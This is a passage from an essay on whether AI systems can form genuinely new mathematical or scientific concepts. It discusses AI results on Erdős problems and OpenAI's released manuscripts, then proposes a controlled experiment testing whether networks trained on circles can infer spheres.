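The exponent is above 1 and does not change as f grows, which disproves the conjecture. The gain is tiny: in the team's worked example, the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor reached 2.

This resembles the step from circle to sphere. Erdős's grid is the case f = 1, and the new arrangements come from letting the number of dimensions grow and projecting the result onto a plane. Alon and colleagues call this growth a novel ingredient, but they trace most of the other parts to earlier work. Mathematicians had already used similar sequences of number systems to construct error-correcting codes and sphere packings, and some had thought of using them against Erdős's conjecture. But perhaps most experts believed the conjecture, so few had reason to look for a counterexample. The model's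 recorded reasoning includes the thought that the enormous complexity of such systems might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a second system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, later reached the central structure of OpenAI's solution after 15 rounds of exploration without internet access. Its developers ran it after the disproof had appeared, so they already knew the conjecture was false.

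### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems make good tests because the training data can't contain the answer, provided the problem really is open. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that were already in print.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set up a more careful test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by Erdős, and he chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult ones that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours.

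Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, of the five models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved one in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three. The requirement to use Lean probably lowers the scores, because a short argument can become an enormous program when written in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

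*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. The training data of every model Epoch had tested ended in June or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the problems, so the models could not have learned the solutions from it. They could have learned the methods, though, and they could also consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

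### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

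A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Only one of the thirty had a proof checked in Lean. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

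Even if every proof is correct, outsiders can't tell how the model found it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which model or prompts it used, and nobody outside the company can search the training data. Nearly every manuscript supposedly came from one agent answering one prompt, but Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until others can replicate them. The origin of an earlier result was disputed. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI denied this.

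### New theorems and new concepts

There is no longer serious doubt that AI systems can produce new knowledge, but that is a low standard. In *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, Masley uses the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief and points out that even a Google search can give someone a justified true belief that nobody has had before. A pocket calculator can do the same by multiplying two long numbers for the first time. Requiring a new concept sets a higher standard, which a new theorem need not meet. For example, Engadget lists a solution to the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture among OpenAI's claims. The conjecture concerns how small a region can be if it contains a line segment pointing in every direction. The model didn't have to come up with the four-dimensional version, because mathematicians had long since stated the conjecture for any number of dimensions.

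The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is the best-documented candidate for a new concept. It seems new because the model varied the number of dimensions, which Erdős's construction had fixed, in a problem about points in a plane. But number theorists had been varying the same quantity for decades. Since both the problem and the technique were in the literature, the disproof looks more like a held-out combination than a structurally new concept. This case is consistent with Heninger's claim that networks only recombine, but if recombination can overturn a conjecture that most experts may have believed, the limit he describes is less restrictive than it sounds.

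Defenders of the models can also object that the standard is unfair. A proof in Lean applies fixed rules to a few axioms, and a definition usually abbreviates a longer expression. At that level every theorem is a recombination, including those of hyperbolic geometry, which Heninger counts as a human invention that enlarged the span. Many celebrated human ideas also had clear predecessors. Anyone who accepts hyperbolic geometry as a new concept therefore has to judge an AI system's definitions the same way, by whether they organise the subject better than the old ones.

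Few people have been able to make that judgement about the 722 manuscripts. According to Infobae, the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A Lean check doesn't help, because it confirms that the steps are valid, not that a definition introduces a useful idea.

The manuscripts may also contain evidence about whether a model can propose ideas without being asked. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

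## How to test the step from circles to spheres, and what no such test can show

Nobody outside OpenAI can search the data behind those manuscripts or find out who posed the problems. An experiment with circles can avoid both difficulties, because a short program can generate every training example and the experimenter chooses every question. The experiment described here is a proposal, so its outcomes are predictions.

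### One task and four training sets

A small neural network, initialized with random weights, takes a shape's name and size and the three coordinates of a point, and outputs "inside" or "outside". For a circle of size 1 around the origin, the point (0.6, 0, 0) is inside and (1.2, 0, 0) is outside. After training, the experimenter keeps the name "circle" and asks about points above and below the plane z = 0. The network's answers define a solid whose surface lies where "inside" changes to "outside".

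Outline drawings would be a worse format. A sphere, an upright cylinder and a cone all have a circular outline from above, so a network's drawings could not show the difference between them.

The experimenter trains separate networks on four sets of points, which reveal different amounts about the third dimension.

| Set | Training points | What the sphere requires |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circles of several sizes, all in the plane z = 0 | Hyperpolation |
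| B | Set A plus a few labelled points off the plane | Extrapolation |
| C | One circle of size 1, turned into many planes through its centre | Interpolation |
| D | Set A plus squares with cubes and triangles with tetrahedra | A held-out combination |

Set C should come first because it is the easiest. The turned circles together cover the sphere, and if the training points in each plane reach out to twice the circle's radius, their convex hull contains the whole sphere. A network that fails here cannot learn the solid even from nearby examples, so we can conclude nothing from its failures on the other sets. A network that succeeds has shown only that it can fill gaps between the training circles. The size of those gaps matters. With 18 planes through the vertical axis, 10 degrees apart, no point on the sphere is more than 5 degrees from a training circle. With only the three coordinate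 planes, some points are 35 degrees away, and the dented sphere x² + y² + z² − 1 + xyz = 0 fits all three circles as well as the true sphere does.

An ordinary network will probably fail on set A, since its weights on z keep their random starting values. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied this situation as a security problem in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. When all the training data lie in a flat subspace, the untrained weights can make the output change steeply as soon as an input leaves that subspace, and the same small push can flip the answers for many inputs. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduces the effect. Like weight decay, the penalty brings the solid closer to a cylinder. The proofs are informative only when many directions are missing. With one missing direction, the theorem about steep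 changes guarantees only a 6 per cent probability that they occur.

If an ordinary network produced a sphere from set A, the experimenter should check for data leakage, lucky initial weights or a symmetry hidden in the design before concluding that the network had formed a new concept. Failure would be weak evidence that it can't form one, because a cylinder fits the same data.

In set B, points farther from the plane are more informative, because the sphere and the cylinder barely differ near it. Among points chosen at random at height z, within 2 units of the vertical axis, the share that distinguishes the two solids is z²/4, which is 1% at height 0.2 and 16% at height 0.8. The experimenter should therefore vary both the number of points and their height. If a network switches from the cylinder to the sphere after a few dozen informative points, it had lacked evidence, but if it needs many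 thousands, it may just be filling in the space piece by piece.

### Do cubes and tetrahedra help?

Set D gives the network examples of "square" and "triangle" at every height but of "circle" only at height zero. The flat square is the middle slice of the cube, and the triangle is the base of the tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Success would show that the network can transfer what it learns about the third dimension from some shapes to another.

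These pairs do not single out the sphere as the solid that corresponds to a circle. Slices parallel to the base of a cube are identical squares, and those of a tetrahedron are triangles that shrink to a point. Applying the same patterns to a circle gives a short cylinder or a cone. To reach the sphere, the network must instead learn that each solid keeps the definition of its flat shape and adds a coordinate. A network that answers "cone" may therefore have learned well from its examples.

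Tilted squares and octahedra would be a better choice than triangles and tetrahedra. An octahedron has eight triangular faces and is the "sphere" for taxi distance, just as the cube is the "sphere" for the chess king's distance. All the solids then share one definition and differ only in how distance is measured. But a network could now take a new shortcut by averaging the octahedron and the cube. At height 0.8, the octahedron reaches 0.2 units from the axis along x, the cube reaches 1, and the sphere reaches 0.6, which is exactly their average. The shortcut would give the right answer at that height but not at height 0.6, where the average is 0.7 and the sphere reaches 0.8.

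*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) reports an experiment with the same structure as set D, with rotation in place of the third dimension. Perin and Deny rotated pictures of handwritten digits to eight angles and trained three kinds of network on them, leaving out the upright pictures of one digit. They compare this to the situation of a child who can look at toys from every side but sees heavy furniture from only a few. The networks did well on new pictures of the kinds they had seen and much worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 epochs didn't help.

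Using more angles helped, but apparently not because the networks had learned what rotation is. According to Perin and Deny's theory, a network succeeds when the digits are distinct enough and the poses close enough together that the missing pose resembles its neighbours. They conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry their designers did not build in. If this also holds for solids, set D will not help an ordinary network much, even if the network learns the cube completely.

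### Learning a generalisation and learning to generalise

A designer could add more pairs to set D until the network succeeded, but this would change what the success means. The image-to-video models that Ord discusses show why. A photograph has no single correct continuation, but some are clearly better than others, since autumn leaves fall from trees and do not fly back up. Stable Video Diffusion, one of these models, produces good continuations. For example, given a picture of a train, it moves the train forward and leaves the smoke where it is.

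Ord explains the success by distinguishing learning a generalisation from learning to generalise. A network that learns a generalisation is given points with their values and has to extend the pattern to new points. An image-to-video model instead learns the function that turns a photograph into a film, which Ord presumes it does mostly by interpolation and extrapolation from its training set.

Set D can use single points as training examples, as in the version above, or whole shapes. With whole shapes, the network receives a flat shape and has to return a solid, so a square with its cube is one example, and two such pairs give the network very little to learn from.

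The experimenter can add more pairs and plot the score against their number. If the network produces the sphere only after hundreds of pairs, it has acquired a trained skill rather than inferred the sphere from circles. Training that skill may be the better goal for a useful product, and Ord suggests that training specialised systems this way could work better than hoping that general models will go beyond their data.

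### Scoring the rival answers

Marking each network only as right or wrong would discard most of the result. The experimenter should also measure how closely the network's solid matches other solids with the same circle at height zero. One way is to move straight up from a point inside the circle and record the height at which the network's answer changes to "outside".

| Solid | How it continues the circle | Height above (0.6, 0, 0) | Height above the centre |
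|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | Shrinks steadily to a point | 0.4 | 1 |
| Sphere | Keeps the distance from the centre | 0.8 | 1 |
| Tall cone | Shrinks half as fast | 0.8 | 2 |
| Short cylinder | Repeats it up to height 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ellipsoid | Stretches the sphere to twice its height | 1.6 | 2 |
| Endless cylinder | Repeats it forever | No limit | No limit |

Neither column alone identifies the sphere, because the tall cone matches it in one and the short cylinder matches it in the other. The test therefore needs many vertical lines. It should also score the ellipsoid separately, because a network that produces an ellipsoid has the right kind of curve but the wrong scale.

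*SURFACEBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for recovering the equations of surfaces from data, scores whole surfaces by two measures. Chamfer distance is the average gap between two surfaces, and Hausdorff distance is the largest gap. If a network produced a sphere that was perfect except for one thin spike half a unit long, the Chamfer distance would be tiny and the Hausdorff distance would be 0.5. Many methods in the benchmark fitted a surface well between −5 and 5 on each axis but did much worse between 5 and 10. Fitting that outer range is extrapolation, because the data varied along every axis, so set A should be harder still.

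In their experiment with bars, Lucas and colleagues compared each participant's answers with a list of candidate functions, including one that always gives the middle value, as someone with no idea might. They tested ten points along the training line, ten beyond its ends, and others off the line. The circle experiment needs the same three groups of test points, because a network that cannot handle a circle of a new size in the familiar plane has not learned the rule it is supposed to extend.

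### Auditing the training data

The generated sets are simple to audit. A program can confirm that z is zero in every example of set A, and that no point off the plane in set D is labelled "circle". Pictures and text are harder to check, because nobody can list every property they contain.

A test can also look new when the training data already covers it. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, set up more than 700 tests by withholding groups of materials, such as all those containing magnesium. The models did well on most of them. The team then mapped the materials by the models' internal codes for them or by measured properties, and estimated how densely the training data surrounded each test case. An earlier study had used materials with five or more elements to demonstrate an emergent ability, but 92 per cent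 of these materials lay in regions that the training data already covered.

The few hard tests gave different results. When Li and colleagues withheld all compounds of oxygen, 87 per cent of the test cases in one database lay outside the region covered by the training data, and the predictions for them were almost worthless. Adding more data from the familiar region could even make predictions worse. In the test on withheld hydrogen compounds, the error grew fivefold as the training set increased from about 10,000 to a million materials.

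The team also points out that removing all cubic crystals leaves very similar ones with slightly distorted lattices. Deleting every perfect sphere but leaving slightly flattened ones would likewise withhold very little.

Such a map can be misleading if it is built from the tested model's own internal codes. A network that has learned what circles and spheres have in common might place them close together, and the experimenter would then mistake its success for coverage by the training data. The experimenter should therefore also measure distance in the concept parameters, where the change from two dimensions to three stays visible.

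Reporting how far each solved problem lies from the training data would help readers judge the success. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a study of networks that write programs, found that on out-of-distribution tests the solved problems lay significantly closer to the training examples than the unsolved ones. On one ordinary test set, distance made almost no difference. A network whose successes cluster near its training examples has probably not learned a rule that works everywhere.

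However, a point's distance from the training data does not show whether the data determine its answer. *Exactness at Inference* demonstrates this with the function sin(x² + y²), using training points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin and test points between 2.2 and 4. Because the sine repeats, a learner that has found the formula can work out 56.3 per cent of the test values from parts of the curve it has already seen. These points were on average farther from the training data than the rest, so a detector based on distance flagged the wrong ones. Similarly, the top of the sphere is one unit from the training plane, but anyone who assumes rotational symmetry can rotate it onto a training point.

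Copies of test cases in the training data are another form of leakage, and they raise some learners' scores more than others'. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) planted duplicates in 2,047 data sets. At a duplication rate of 10 per cent, the standardised effect on the score was 0.37 for naive Bayes, which memorises little, and 1.11 for unrestricted decision trees, which can memorise every row. By analogy, a large network would probably gain more than a small one from a few spheres accidentally left in the training data.

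When an image generator draws a convincing ball, the experimenter must also check whether it copied one from its training data. Standard checks can give false positives. In *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026), an established copying statistic, read in the usual way, flagged 10 of 24 generators that had copied nothing. A count of near-duplicates flagged none of those 24 and identified all four generators that had copied. Because balls look alike even without copying, the experimenter should compare the drawing with pictures both inside and outside the training set.

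Text needs a similar control. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) checks whether a passage remains likely after unrelated openings drawn from the training data. In one collection designed for testing memorisation, about 40 per cent of the passages were common ones whose likelihood did not depend much on their opening. The same check works for a language model that answers "sphere" to a question about circles. If it gives that answer almost as often after questions about squares or the weather, the mention of circles had little effect on the answer.

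### Controls for the experiment

Apart from clean data, a suitable output format and rival scores, the experiment needs six safeguards.

| Requirement | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| A pass mark set before training | Choosing a definition of success that fits the results |
| Several random starts | Reporting a lucky network as typical |
| More than one means of elicitation | Mistaking an unsuitable question for a missing ability |
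| A positive control, trained on spheres | Blaming the data for a network that is too small |
| A human comparison | Expecting an inference that people don't make either |
| Several pairs of concepts | Treating one success as a general ability |

The test could count as passed if, in eight of ten networks, the solid produced shares at least 95 per cent of its volume with the sphere and no rival shape matches it more closely. People who disagree about what networks can do should settle the pass mark together before training starts.

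Random starts matter most on set A, where untrained weights shape the solid. If one start in ten happens to give a solid closer to a sphere than to any rival, an experimenter who trains ten networks and reports only the best would announce a success 65 per cent of the time.

Park and colleagues found hidden abilities in image models, which is a reason to use several means of elicitation. They also cite language models that did poorly on several tasks in BIG-Bench, a large test collection, until researchers prompted them to reason step by step. For the point network, the experimenter could train a simple classifier to read "inside" or "outside" from the internal activity. The classifier must train only on points in the plane, because otherwise it might learn the sphere itself and the experimenter would wrongly credit the network with it.

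The positive control shows how accurate a network of this size can be, and the pass mark should allow for that. In *Exactness at Inference*, a ReLU network with twelve hidden units, trained to trace a circle, produced a twelve-cornered polygon whose radius was off by up to 0.08. A network like that could have learned the task and still miss a strict pass mark.

Most adults already know that a ball is the solid counterpart of a circle, so a direct question would test their memory. The bars used by Lucas and colleagues can hide the geometry. Three bars represent each point, with lengths that stand for x, y and z, and the third bar stays at its midpoint throughout training. If people then treat the third bar as irrelevant, they have extended the circle to a cylinder, and a network that answers "cylinder" has done no worse than they have.

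The experimenter can test more pairs of concepts by withholding the cube or the octahedron instead of the sphere. At least one pair should have nothing to do with space. For example, multiplying by a whole number is repeated addition, and raising to a whole power is repeated multiplication, so the experimenter could train a network on addition and multiplication, withhold powers, and then test it on them.

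### What would remain uncertain

Because every solid in the scoring table fits set A, a network that answers "sphere" may only have the same bias toward symmetry as the experimenter. The best way to check is to compare its answers on sets A and B. Two networks might both answer "cylinder" at first, but one might switch to "sphere" after twenty informative points while the other still hasn't after two thousand. A strong preference for cylinders could also cause the delay, so the experimenter should run set B again with labels that fit a cone. A network that quickly learns whichever solid the labels fit is responding to the evidence.

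It also helps to include a learner whose inductive bias is known. As *Exactness at Inference* points out, a neural network's bias is spread over its design, starting weights and training procedure, so nobody can inspect it directly. A program that searches for formulas has an explicit list of permitted operations, so running it on set A would show which solid follows from a stated preference.

A small network trained on clean data may fail because it is weak, but nobody can certify that a large network's training data are clean. Training a series of networks on clean data, each ten times larger than the last, would partly solve this problem. If the score on set A stayed flat throughout, weakness would be a poor explanation for the failure. For large existing models, an experimenter can generate random rules and give them invented names, so that the rules themselves are very unlikely to be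 in the training data. One participant in an online discussion of such tests recommends also presenting familiar material under invented names. If a model fails on that too, the names are probably the problem. But these models' training data describe three-dimensional space, so an experimenter can at best test them on new combinations of what they have already learned.

A network with built-in symmetry, such as Levin and Díaz's, can produce the sphere without having learned anything about dimensions. Designers build in symmetry on purpose, and *Warm-starting PDE solvers with any-dimensional machine learning* (2026) develops a similar principle for partial differential equations. The symmetry helps only with the kinds of change it covers. In *Exactness at Inference*, networks designed to ignore angles remained accurate at new angles on the function 1/r², but at new distances from the origin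 their error was 4.88, twice that of ordinary networks.

Every learner starts with some structure, and people got theirs from evolution, which is a fair reason not to disqualify these networks for having it. The experimenter can still measure how much the structure contributes by training a second version in which z has its own weights. If only the version with shared weights produces the sphere, the designer supplied the decisive step by sharing the weights.

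A network that produces a perfect sphere may not have learned the distance rule. If it was trained on set C, it could have stored a hundred small patches of surface without learning any rule. The experimenter can test for this by changing the sphere's size or, if the design allows it, adding a fourth coordinate. Stored patches will then give wrong answers where the distance rule gives right ones. Such tests can make the distance rule more plausible but cannot prove it, because no finite list of questions rules out every other mechanism.

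A formula search is easier to inspect. The program in *Exactness at Inference* recovered sin(x² + y²), and the next-best formula had an error about thirty orders of magnitude larger. Without sine in the program's list of operations, the best candidates were within 4 per cent of each other and all fitted poorly, a sign that something was missing. Ordinary networks show no such sign. Networks built from sine units fitted the training data at least ten times better than ReLU networks but were still badly wrong at new distances. But somebody has to choose the operations for a formula search, and the sphere is easy to find once "add another square" is one of them.

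Finally, success with shapes may not carry over to scientific ideas. Anyone can write down the number of dimensions, and the experimenter knows the answer in advance, but in the heliocentrism study a judge had to decide whether a vague sentence expressed the idea. The proposed test also includes z in the input from the start, so it doesn't test whether the network can introduce a third dimension or identify it as worth exploring.

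More pairs of concepts would narrow this gap but not close it. The better reply is that researchers can use shapes to test their methods before relying on them for harder subjects. An experimenter could secretly add ten labelled spheres to a set of a million flat shapes and see whether a colleague's audit finds them. If the audit misses them, it is unlikely to find every trace of a deleted theory in a library of old books.
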